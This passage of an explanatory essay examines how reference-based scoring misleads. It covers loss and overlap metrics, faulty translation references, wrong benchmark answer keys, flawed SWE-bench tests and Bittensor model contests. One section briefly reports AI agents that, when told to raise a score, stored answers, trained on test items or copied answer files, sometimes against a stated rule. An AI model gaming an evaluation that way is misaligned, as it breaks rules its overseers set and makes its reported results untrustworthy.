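−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − p(y)] ≤ 0

where the sums cover the answers that the staff might give. Both sides are equal only if q = p. The lowest expected loss therefore belongs to the model that imitates the staff exactly. A model that differs from them has a higher loss, even if it differs by being right more often.

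Suppose a question has two possible answers and the staff choose the right one 80% of the time. The table shows the expected loss for models that give different probabilities to the right answer.

| Probability of the right answer | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 1.38 |

The exact imitator has a loss of 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), while the model that is 99% sure of the right answer has 0.93, which is worse than tossing a coin. When the staff are right, the 99% model's loss is only 0.21 nats lower than the imitator's. When they are wrong, its loss is 4.61, compared with the imitator's 1.61. The penalty has no upper limit for this score, because a model that was completely certain of the right answer would have an infinite loss after one wrong reference.

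The harm done by imitating the staff depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If they slip at random on one question in five, an imitator that always writes its most probable answer will be right every time, which makes it better than the staff. But if the staff are consistently wrong about clearance items, an exact imitator will be wrong about them too.

### Loss also depends on confidence

A more accurate model can have a higher loss even when every reference is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence in its choice. If its accuracy is a and its confidence is 1 − γ, its loss is

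−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

By this formula, a model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. A model with 99% confidence needs 89.3% accuracy to match that loss, so at 85% accuracy it would have a higher loss than the first model despite making fewer mistakes.

This penalty is easier to defend than the one for disagreeing with wrong references. A model that is 99% confident but right only 85% of the time is overconfident, and a shop might reasonably prefer a more cautious one. In the example with the unreliable staff, though, the model that is 99% confident may be right 99% of the time, and its confidence is too high only as a prediction of what the staff will write.

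Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of similar lengths, versions with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses. Choosing a model by its loss is therefore especially risky when the test differs from the training data.

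### How style can outweigh substance

In a longer reply, the loss counts every word equally, even though some words matter more to the customer. Suppose a stored reply has 100 words and only one of them, the number of days, decides whether the answer is right. A vendor fine-tunes its model on the staff's emails, and the model learns their greetings and favorite phrases. This lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on each of the other 99 words, for example by raising a word's probability from 60% to 63%, for a total gain of 4.95 nats.

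If the same training reduces the probability of the decisive word from 90% to 10%, it adds ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 nats to the loss on that word. The loss on the whole reply still falls by 2.75 nats, even though the model now usually gets the number of days wrong. Reducing the probability to 1% would add only 4.50 nats, so the vendor's score would still improve.

A single mistake affects the average loss less as the text gets longer. Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a common type of language model that has to copy a string of bits. If such a model can copy one string with complete certainty however long the string becomes, it fails to copy some other long strings, each with one bit changed. Yet its average loss on these strings approaches zero as they get longer.

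### Word overlap

Word overlap makes the same problem easy to see. Take the reference "The train to Leeds leaves at nine" and two answers:

- "The train to Leeds leaves at ten" is wrong. It shares six of its seven words with the reference, so its unigram F1 is 0.86.
- "It departs at 9:00 from platform 4" is right and tells the traveler which platform to go to. It shares only "at" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.14.

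If the scorer treated "9:00" and "nine" as the same word, the right answer would still get only 0.29.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured how little some overlap scores depend on meaning. They scored one human caption for each of 5,000 images against four other human captions of the same image, and the BLEU score was 19.95 out of 100. Replacing "people" with a placeholder throughout lowered the score to 19.53, while replacing "a" lowered it to 9.20. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it only to 19.63.

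The drop is large mainly because "a" is much more common than "people". Per word replaced, the two lower the score by about the same amount, although a caption without "a" is still clear. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced the same number of random content words, which carry meaning, BLEU fell to 13.63, a smaller drop than replacing "a" caused.

Overlap scores also favor typical wording. On the same image captions, people averaged a BLEU of 19.5 when compared with each other, while a captioning system got 30.3. Caglayan and colleagues submitted "A man is playing" as the caption for each of 670 short videos and got a BLEU of 30.6, while one of the best systems of the time got 47.9. The constant caption gains from common words and phrases that appear in many references. A person who notices something unusual in a video uses words that probably don't appear in any of them.

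Newer scores that compare numerical representations of the text reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BERTScore, a widely used score of this type, can rank a wrong translation above a right one because the wrong one's words are more similar to the reference.

Repeating a reference's mistakes also raises an overlap score. Gehrmann and colleagues describe table-to-text datasets whose references contain facts that aren't in the table. A system that invents similar facts scores higher than one that uses only what the table contains. Human translations used as references are often flawed too. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that 19% to 87% of their segments, depending on the language pair, contain at least one marked error.

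### The entropy floor

The expected loss is the entropy H(p) plus the divergence. The divergence can't be negative, so no model can have an expected loss below H(p) on replies that the staff have yet to write. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. As a model improves at prediction, its expected loss falls toward H(p).

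A model that has memorized the stored replies can have a loss below the floor. In the two-answer example, the floor is 0.50. On 1,000 such questions, an exact imitator's loss would usually be within about 0.03 of that value. A vendor's model with a loss of 0.30 on the stored replies would almost certainly have been trained on them.

The shop would rarely know the floor for ordinary text. Henighan and colleagues estimated it for several sets of images by extrapolating from models of different sizes, but couldn't get a meaningful estimate for natural language. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, the loss alone doesn't show how much comes from the entropy of the text and how much from the model's shortcomings. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate of 3.59 for math solutions relied on a similar extrapolation. The earlier comparison with last week's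 replies avoids this problem because both sets should have about the same floor.

The floor also depends on the model's input. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes it as a property of the data, the uncertainty that remains about the next word once the preceding words are known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise defines the floor relative to the model's input. If one vendor's model also receives the name of the employee who wrote each reply, it can predict the wording better without having memorized anything. The shop should therefore give every model the same information before comparing their losses.

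A loss of zero is usually not a sensible target either. If GPT-4 chooses its words with any randomness, even an exact copy of it has a loss above zero on new text from GPT-4. One reply in *Does head-to-head loss on the evaluation set measure capabilities or merely style?*, a discussion of a Nous Research leaderboard that measured models' loss on text written by GPT-4, wrongly equated zero loss with having GPT-4's accuracy.

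### When imitation is the goal

Sometimes the goal is to match the references. The clearest case is distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, usually because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Here p describes the larger model's outputs, and the divergence measures how far the smaller model still is from the larger one. Omurtag and Fenton make a similar exception for medical tests. Comparing a new test with the established one is straightforward if the new test is only meant to be a cheaper or easier version of it, but becomes a problem if the new test is supposed to be better.

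Matching also works for fixed formats. If the shop's software accepts only "RETURN-30" as the code for a 30-day return, a model that writes "30-day return" has made a mistake and should score lower. The same applies to legal notices that have to appear word for word.

Questions with one correct answer also work if someone has checked the references and the scorer accepts equivalent forms such as "9:00" and "nine". But the remaining wrong references matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, and two models have true accuracies of 97% and 99%. With independent errors and c at 0.6, the better model leads by only 1.8 points. If the weaker model has learned to repeat half of the wrong references, it gains about 2.5 points and takes the lead.

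Gehrmann and colleagues note that comparison with references becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is. A single email to the shop can require both a factual answer and an open-ended explanation. The number of days a customer has to return a kettle is easy to compare with a checked reference. But there are many good ways to explain the policy to an annoyed customer, so a high matching score for that part of the reply is useful only if the shop wants its model to write like its staff.

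## How often are references worse than the outputs they grade?

To find out how often references are worse than outputs, someone has to judge both directly, for example by comparing the reference translation and the model's with the original text. A matching score can't be used for this, because every difference from the reference lowers the output's score, even when the output is better.

A reference can contain mistakes and still be better than the outputs it grades. Most audits count the faulty references but don't compare them with the outputs. Translation is the best-documented field because contest organizers have people rate the references the same way they rate the systems' translations.

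### Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on new texts. For some language pairs, annotators mark each error in the systems' translations and in the human reference. A minor error usually adds 1 point, a major one 5, and a passage that isn't a translation 25, so lower totals are better. *REBEAL* collected these ratings for 2022 to 2024. Two of the contests had two references each.

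| Year | Languages | Rank of the reference | Reference segments with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3 and 35.6 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9 and 47.6 |
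| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8 |

The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The widest gap in 2024 was in Spanish, where the reference averaged 0.55 penalty points and GPT-4 averaged 0.12. The gaps were much smaller in the other two pairs. The better German reference averaged 1.96 points and the machine output 1.69, while the Chinese reference averaged 1.38 and the machine output 1.25.

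Three pairs are a small sample, and only English to German appears in all three years. The ranks also ignore statistical uncertainty, so a reference ranked second may be tied with first. But the larger 2025 contest had similar results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human reference was in the winning group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Professional annotators gave most of the ratings, and the organizers picked difficult texts where they had enough material to choose from.

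The error percentages don't reliably indicate which references are worse than the outputs. The Spanish reference had the lowest share of faulty segments in the table, yet seven entries beat it. Annotators also marked the most errors in the systems' translations in the two contests with the highest shares, so those shares partly reflect stricter marking.

The rating method also affects the result. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated eight entries from the 2024 contest. The original ratings separated them into only two groups, while the paper's method separated them into seven. The paper concluded that machine translation is now more accurate than the human reference, but the order of the systems changed depending on the method and which quality was rated.

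### Why professional translations fall short

References can be worse than the outputs they grade partly because of how they are produced. Tom Kocmi, one of the WMT organizers, told the trade publication Slator that the translators work under time pressure, get tired and may not start from a machine translation. Kocmi also thinks claims that machines have matched humans are unreliable.

*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová et al., 2023) examined what people can do with more time. It started from three Czech translations of English news articles, all bought by WMT from a translation agency. Two experts in translation theory were meant to combine the best parts, but the agency's work was often so poor that they mostly wrote their own. One agency version turned "Professor Blair Grubb", a vice-principal at a university, into a professor at "Blair Brubb University". Four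 professional translators, four non-experts and three translation students then rated all the versions of 20 documents, and the experts' version scored significantly higher than the agency's.

This means that a system can beat the stored reference without beating the best human translators. For scoring, though, only the stored reference matters.

### Putting errors into references on purpose

*REBEAL* also measures how much a bad reference changes a score. It starts with 705 segments for each of three language pairs (English into German, Chinese and Korean) whose references people had already corrected. It then damages each reference in seven ways:

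- typing errors
- fragments left in English
- a translation into the wrong language
- the neighboring segment instead of the right one
- an extra, unsupported segment
- a reversed negation
- a swapped name, such as "Pablo Picasso's painting" for "Vicente Siso's painting"

The system's translation is the same in both comparisons, so if the scoring works properly, it should score higher against the clean reference than against the damaged one. To see whether the damage affects rankings, the researchers scored nine translation systems against both sets of references and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

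Five of the seven kinds of damage reversed at most two pairs. Swapped names reversed up to 8 of the 36 pairs, with the most for English to Chinese under chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. Under MetricX and xCOMET, which learn from human ratings of translations, swapped names reversed only one to three pairs. These two metrics handled references in the wrong language worse than chrF did, with three or four pairs reversed.

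The result for swapped names is hard to interpret. chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, although replacing a name should make a reference slightly less similar to a correct translation. It also rose most where the fewest names had changed. A few new names can't produce such an increase, so the rest of the text must have become more similar to the systems' translations. GPT-5.5, which wrote the versions with swapped names, may also have reworded the sentences. The eight reversals show that references can change a ranking, but they probably overstate the effect of a wrong name alone.

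The researchers also tested naturally occurring errors in references. The 2024 English-to-German contest had two human references, and annotators found no fault with the second one in 288 segments. The researchers scored those translations against the first reference. The average chrF was 59.9 where the first reference was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was flawed. Some of that gap may be due to the segments themselves, because CometKiwi, a score that doesn't use a reference, was also lower on the segments with flawed first references.

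### Earlier evidence from translation and summaries

Accurate references can also mislead. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original (translationese), and overlap scores then favor systems that do the same. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase the German references from the 2019 contest as much as possible. Raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Yet BLEU agreed better with human rankings of the 22 systems when it used the paraphrases (the rank correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.91). Freitag and colleagues also built a set from the best-rated of four references for each sentence. Its accuracy rating was 95.3, but using it brought BLEU no closer to the human rankings than using the paraphrases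 did.

A reference can bias human raters too. In 2019, WMT's results suggested that a Facebook system had matched human translators from German to English. Raters had compared the machine translations, and a second human translation, with a human reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, noticed that the Facebook system's wording was much closer to the reference than the second human's was (a BLEU of 35.9 against 21.9). Toral then had two professional translators and one non-translator rank all three versions without treating any of them as the reference. Both translators preferred the second human's version to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to the reference. The original raters had probably marked down the best of the three translations for differing from the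 reference.

In 2022, Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models fine-tuned on reference summaries, although GPT-3's scored lower on overlap with those references. A 2023 study by Tianyi Zhang and colleagues traced much of this mismatch to the references. People rated the reference summaries in two standard news datasets below the best models' summaries, but they rated new summaries by freelance writers about as good as the models'.

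### Answer keys

For questions with a single correct answer, the reference is the answer key, and experts can check it by solving the problem again. Answer keys' error rate varies greatly between tests.

Ordinary exams contain fairly few errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, looking closely at those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in the same high school exam. For MMLU, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 questions to an expert review, MMLU-Redux, which had labeled 9 of them (2.4%) as flawed. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%.

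Even heavily used tests contain undiscovered errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high school math section after an earlier team had already cleaned both. Some answer keys treated a constant percentage change as a fixed amount. A car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 81% of its original price after two years, not 80%.

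Expert-level tests are much worse. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists check each question and answer, and had models attempt the problems independently. Their own experts made the final decisions. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. They corrected 1,143 (46%), though some corrections changed only the formatting or the worked solution, and they couldn't settle the remaining 689. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in a 2025 review that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong (cited by Ansari, Sun and colleagues, whose physics audit appears below).

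After Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty questions or answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those items rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across all the text questions, the models gained about 8 to 12 points, but their ranking stayed the same. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the reviewers looked for errors partly where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

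The error rate in HLE is high partly because of how its organizers chose the questions. They wanted problems that leading models couldn't solve, and a problem with a wrong answer key can seem too hard for every model because correct answers are marked wrong.

Suppose an author writes 1,000 questions and gives 50 of them a wrong answer key. A model correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound questions and never matches a wrong key. If the author keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. Filtering alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%. A better model would raise it further. At 99% accuracy, only about 10 sound questions would remain, so most of the keys would be wrong.

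*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of questions, each of which at least two of five models had to get wrong. Many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, and some revised their answers too. Authors then rechecked every question that no model had solved, the group in which this kind of selection leaves the most errors.

The same selection inflates the error rates that audits find. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, check those answers for 612 medical questions. Both rejected 125 of them, or 20%. But the 612 included 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed and 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, so the rate for the whole test must be far lower. Removing the 125 questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and didn't change the ranking,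 except to separate two models that had been tied.

No doctor has confirmed those 125 errors. As Kim, Garg and colleagues found, models often give the same wrong answers, so a model checking the key may agree with other models when they are all wrong. On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that wasn't in the key. The reviewers rejected the key for 59 of these, and in 45 cases the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer.

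### An audit by physicists

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because faculty and graduate researchers checked questions in their own subfields. The table shows their findings for six physics benchmarks and GPT-5.6-Sol's score (in percent) before and after they corrected the problems. "Defective" includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers.

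| Benchmark | Questions | Defective | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists examined only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, so the rest may include more defective ones. The earlier CritPt score covers all 70 of that benchmark's problems.

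Of the 308 errors the physicists classified, 194 came from defective questions or reference answers and only 19 from the model. In the other 95 cases, the reference and the model were both right, but the scoring program failed to match them. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program gave the answer no credit. Such failures explain most of the increase on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where the references were mostly sound.

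The CritPt result has a similar explanation. The official solutions are not public, so the physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against their solutions before any questions were repaired. Most of the gap from the published 32.3% therefore came from the scoring or the hidden references, and the audit can't separate the two.

Removing defective questions only from those GPT-5.6-Sol failed gives it an advantage over other models. CMT-Benchmark avoids this problem because the physicists checked all 50 questions and repaired all but one of the defective ones. GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro on this benchmark by 10.5 points before the corrections and 9.2 points afterwards. The defects had made both models look worse than they were but had barely affected the comparison between them.

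### Tests that reject correct programs

In programming, the reference is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified uses the tests that came with the original bug fixes. Many of these tests check details of how one programmer happened to solve the problem, even though they should accept any correct solution.

OpenAI knew about this in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them. In 2026, it took another look at 138 of the 500, all tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws:

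- In 35.5%, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a tool to read type hints in Python code, but its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A working solution with any other function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One original fix had dealt with three bugs at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
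- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and there may be others among the 362 that OpenAI didn't review. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was hardly any room for honest improvement.

A model that remembers the original fix can score higher because it knows which function name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination OpenAI noticed. The two failures of fixed-dataset scoring reinforce each other here, because the tests mark down a model that finds its own correct solution and reward one that has memorized the reference.

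OpenAI later stopped recommending the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a researcher's final judgment found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some errors help the model, since the engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests weak enough to let an incomplete solution pass. The best models reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks.

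### What references still do well

Most outputs are still worse than a good reference. In the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese contest, the human translation beat 13 of the other 14 entries. A system near the bottom of that ranking would probably improve by imitating the human translation.

Scores that use references are still among the best at predicting human judgments of translations, according to a 2025 comparison cited in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026). *In the Blind* also shows that human references are hard to replace. The 2026 WMT contest had none for ten language pairs, so the researchers had seven models translate the texts and used automatic quality scores to choose the best versions. Their first method chose a text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian where the target was Kazakh. They fixed this, but people still rated some of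 the final references up to 17 points below the strongest systems.

References can also contain information that the model never had. For the Czech speech recordings in the 2025 contest, the reference translators worked from transcripts that people had corrected by watching the videos, while the contestants got the videos and an uncorrected automatic transcript. The shop's staff have a similar advantage if they can look up a customer's order before replying. A vendor's model that sees only the email may write a more polished answer and still be wrong about when the return period ends.

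Extra information is less useful when nobody could reasonably have guessed it. The name "get_annotation" also came from context the model didn't have, but knowing it wouldn't have improved the program.

Finally, the people who judge the references make mistakes and have their own preferences. In Toral's study, the non-translator preferred the machine's version to the second human's by 66% to 19%, while both professionals preferred the human's. Even the professionals often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was between 0.24 and 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the shop asked its customers to compare a staff reply with a model's, they might well choose the friendlier one without noticing that it gave the wrong deadline.

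### Where the reference ceiling matters now

The ceiling starts to matter when a model's outputs contain about as few mistakes as the references. The best systems have reached this point in translation between several major languages, and they reached it years ago in news summarization. The ceiling also matters for expert-level questions with unchecked answers and for programming tests taken from old bug fixes. In these two areas, a low score may reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the model.

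For ordinary exams with 2% or 3% of wrong keys, the ceiling matters mainly when comparing models that get almost everything right.

The shop's stored replies may be worse than the model's if staff wrote them in a hurry and from memory while the model was given the returns policy, but they may be better if staff checked each order. To find out, the shop could take 100 of the emails and have someone who knows the policy compare the staff's reply with the model's, without knowing which is which. If that person preferred the model's reply 65 times, the result would be unlikely to be luck, and a higher matching score would no longer be a good reason to choose a vendor.

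## What have contestants done when rewards depended on the score?

Contestants have stored answers in their programs, trained models on test items and copied answer files, sometimes after reading a rule that forbade it. Some were people competing for cryptocurrency, and others were AI agents that researchers had told to raise a score. Most of what we know about the paid contests comes from their organizers, who publish few figures. The experiments with agents are better documented.

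### Contests that pay for models

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI. It is divided into contests called subnets, and each subnet's owner decides what contestants must produce and how to score it. Contestants, called miners, submit work, which validators score and rank. The validators record their rankings on the blockchain, and the network combines them and pays out newly created tokens accordingly. *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) estimates that miners had earned about $5 million in one contest for language models.

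This setting is very adversarial, since miners can read the validators' code and may even run a validator themselves. Macrocosmos and colleagues predicted that with a fixed dataset, miners would inevitably memorize it and the contest would become useless. That is more or less what happened in a Bittensor contest for shopping agents.

### Nous Research's contest

In January 2024, Nous Research, a developer of open language models, announced a Bittensor contest for fine-tuned models. Nous complained that public test sets are easy to exploit and lead developers to chase meaningless scores, according to ChainCatcher's *The open-source AI research organization Nous Research announced the establishment of a subnet* (2024). The contest instead ranked models by their loss on new GPT-4 text supplied by another subnet. Taostats' *Subnet 6 (zeta)* (2024) says new data arrived daily. By April, the reference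 text came from both GPT-4 and Claude, according to Shaughnessy's *Nous Research Crypto x AI Masterclass* (2024).

Miners couldn't memorize text that GPT-4 hadn't generated yet. They could train on older text from the same source, but this wasn't cheating, since the contest was meant to reward it. A low loss therefore showed that a model had become better at predicting new text from GPT-4.

People debated whether that made it a better model in a public discussion on the contest's leaderboard page, *Does head-to-head loss on the evaluation set measure capabilities or merely style?* The person who asked the question doubted that loss on GPT-4's text is a good measure of reasoning, coding or math ability. They cited a study in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's outputs gave similar responses but made more mistakes. The person who replied called that study wrong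 and cited models including Orca, CodeLlama and Phi as evidence that fine-tuning can improve reasoning and knowledge. They added that a model with zero loss would have exactly the same accuracy as GPT-4.

Orca and the other examples may well show that fine-tuning can teach a model more than style, but they don't show that the loss measures how much it has learned. A model can become much better at math and still rank below one that has only picked up GPT-4's favorite phrases.

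The claim about zero loss is wrong as stated because of the entropy floor, but it becomes true if we replace zero with the floor. A model that reaches the floor gives every reply the same probability as GPT-4 does, so it will be right as often as GPT-4 on the kind of prompts used in the contest.

This says little about models that are merely close to the floor. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives the limit

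|model's accuracy − GPT-4's accuracy| ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is the model's extra loss above the floor, added up over the whole reply. To guarantee an accuracy within 5 percentage points of GPT-4's, the extra loss can be at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. For a reply of 200 tokens, that's 0.000025 nats per token. A model with an extra loss of 0.05 nats per token, which sounds small, has a total of 10 nats, and the inequality then guarantees nothing at all.

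The loss may still have ranked the contest's models fairly well. To find out, Nous could have tested the submitted models on questions with checked answers and compared the two rankings. The reply didn't mention such a comparison.

Using new text from GPT-4 also left the reference ceiling in place. This was hardly a practical problem in early 2024, when small open models were much weaker than GPT-4, but a contest that used the same references today would penalize many models for giving better answers.

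### Hiding the test until the model is fixed

Macrocosmos, a company that runs several Bittensor contests, says in *Subnet 37* that its fine-tuning contest builds on experience with the Nous contest. Miners started from the best model in the company's pretraining contest and tried to turn it into the best chatbot. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism*, the validators first used the same source of synthetic text as Nous, then switched to another subnet whose text was consistently better.

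The validators needed to test every model on the same data without letting miners know in advance what it would be. The contest did this with the blockchain:

1. A miner uploads a model and records it on the blockchain.
2. The validators wait before they pick up the new submission.
3. They take the hash of a recent block, a number that is practically impossible to predict, and use it to make some of the random choices that determine the test data.
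4. They score the model on that data.

Every validator can read the same hash and make the same choices. Miners can read it too, so the delay is meant to ensure that they have submitted their models before it appears. Otherwise, a miner could work out which data the validators would use and quickly submit a model trained on them. The delay wouldn't help if all the choices came from a small, unchanging pool of text, because a miner could memorize the whole pool, so the contest also needed new text.

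Like the Nous contest, this design protects against memorization but not the reference ceiling, because another model still writes the references. Switching to better text raises the ceiling somewhat.

Only the best model in each competition earned anything. Macrocosmos and colleagues defend a similar rule in their pretraining contest, where the top model gets more than 95% of the reward. They argue that it discourages miners from colluding or entering many models, since only one can win. But it also means that a tiny lead earns almost the entire reward. Because every submitted model is public, a miner could download the leading model, change it slightly and hope to score higher.

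The pretraining contest therefore requires a newer model to beat an older one by 0.5%. If the older model has a perplexity of 8.00 on a batch of text, the newer one has to reach 7.96. This threshold resembles the step in Blum and Hardt's Ladder, but its main purpose is to stop copying. Because of the threshold, a miner in first place who has already trained an even better model has no reason to publish it until a rival catches up. Macrocosmos and colleagues call this a design flaw. They were experimenting with a smaller threshold and planned one that shrinks over time.

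### What miners optimized for

The organizers of the pretraining contest also tested the winning models on text that the contest didn't score. The validators drew random samples from FineWeb Edu, a public dataset far too large to memorize. The table compares the perplexity of the best model in the 7-billion-parameter contest with that of two well-known models of about the same size. Lower perplexity is better.

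| Model | WikiText-103 | RefinedWeb | FineWeb Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

The winner beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb Edu, the dataset that the contest scored. Macrocosmos and colleagues conclude that it matched Falcon on every test, but their own figures show it clearly behind on the other two. Different vocabularies make comparisons between these models unreliable, but they don't easily explain why the winner was ahead on one dataset and behind on two. (Falcon may have an advantage on RefinedWeb, which its own developers created.)

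An earlier winner, a smaller model from when the contest scored models on RefinedWeb, had 35% lower perplexity than GPT-2 Large on that dataset and about 20% lower on the other two. Random sampling kept miners from memorizing the test text but not from tuning their models to the benchmark. The organizers acknowledge that miners have no incentive to train on anything except the scored dataset.

### Gradients

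Gradients is a Bittensor contest run by the company Rayon Labs, and works more like a service. A customer supplies a dataset and chooses a base model, and 8 to 15 miners compete to fine-tune it within a time limit. Subia-Waud (2025), in *Gradients*, describes how the validators keep back 10% of the data, up to 1,000 examples, as a test set. They also have a strong language model generate up to 300 synthetic examples based on the dataset. A miner's result is

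0.7 × test loss + 0.3 × synthetic loss

The best miner on each task gets 3 points, the bottom quarter lose 1 point each, and the rest get nothing. (Longer tasks and larger models count for more.)

The synthetic examples are supposed to prevent overfitting to the test set, but they have less than half its weight. Suppose an honest miner's model has a test loss of 0.80 and a synthetic loss of 0.90, for a total of 0.83. A miner who has obtained the test examples might reach a test loss of 0.40 and a synthetic loss of 1.40, and would win with a lower total of 0.70. In general, lowering the test loss by one point improves the total as long as it raises the synthetic loss by less than 2.33 points.

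Miners may not find it difficult to get the test examples when the dataset is public. The paper's experiments used public datasets such as GSM8K, and a miner who recognized one could download all of it, including the part the validators had held back. Synthetic examples based on the same dataset might not expose a miner who trained on that part, because, as Yang and colleagues showed, training on one version of a question helps with another. A customer's private data would be much safer.

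In Subia-Waud's experiments, models from Gradients had a lower test loss than those from Hugging Face's automated fine-tuning service in 82.8% of comparisons, and beat three other commercial services every time. This is the operator's evaluation of its own product. It also compares many miners' work with a single training run, and the results would look just as good if some miners had trained on the public copies of the test examples.

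A lower loss is also worth paying for only if the customer wants the model to imitate the data.

### Which of these contests are still running?

Macrocosmos called the Nous contest "the previous fine-tuning subnet", so it had at least been replaced. Macrocosmos' own fine-tuning contest may have ended too. The company's documentation still listed it in early March 2026, but by mid-March the menu of its *Subnet Status Update* page no longer did.

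Learn Bittensor described Gradients as active in January 2026, with one main validator run by Rayon Labs and independent auditors checking its work. Gradients may have changed or closed since. Similar contests were still running in September 2026, when Feval's *Bittensor Subnet 47* was inviting miners to improve shared models and publishing each validator's verdict.

### Shopping agents that didn't shop

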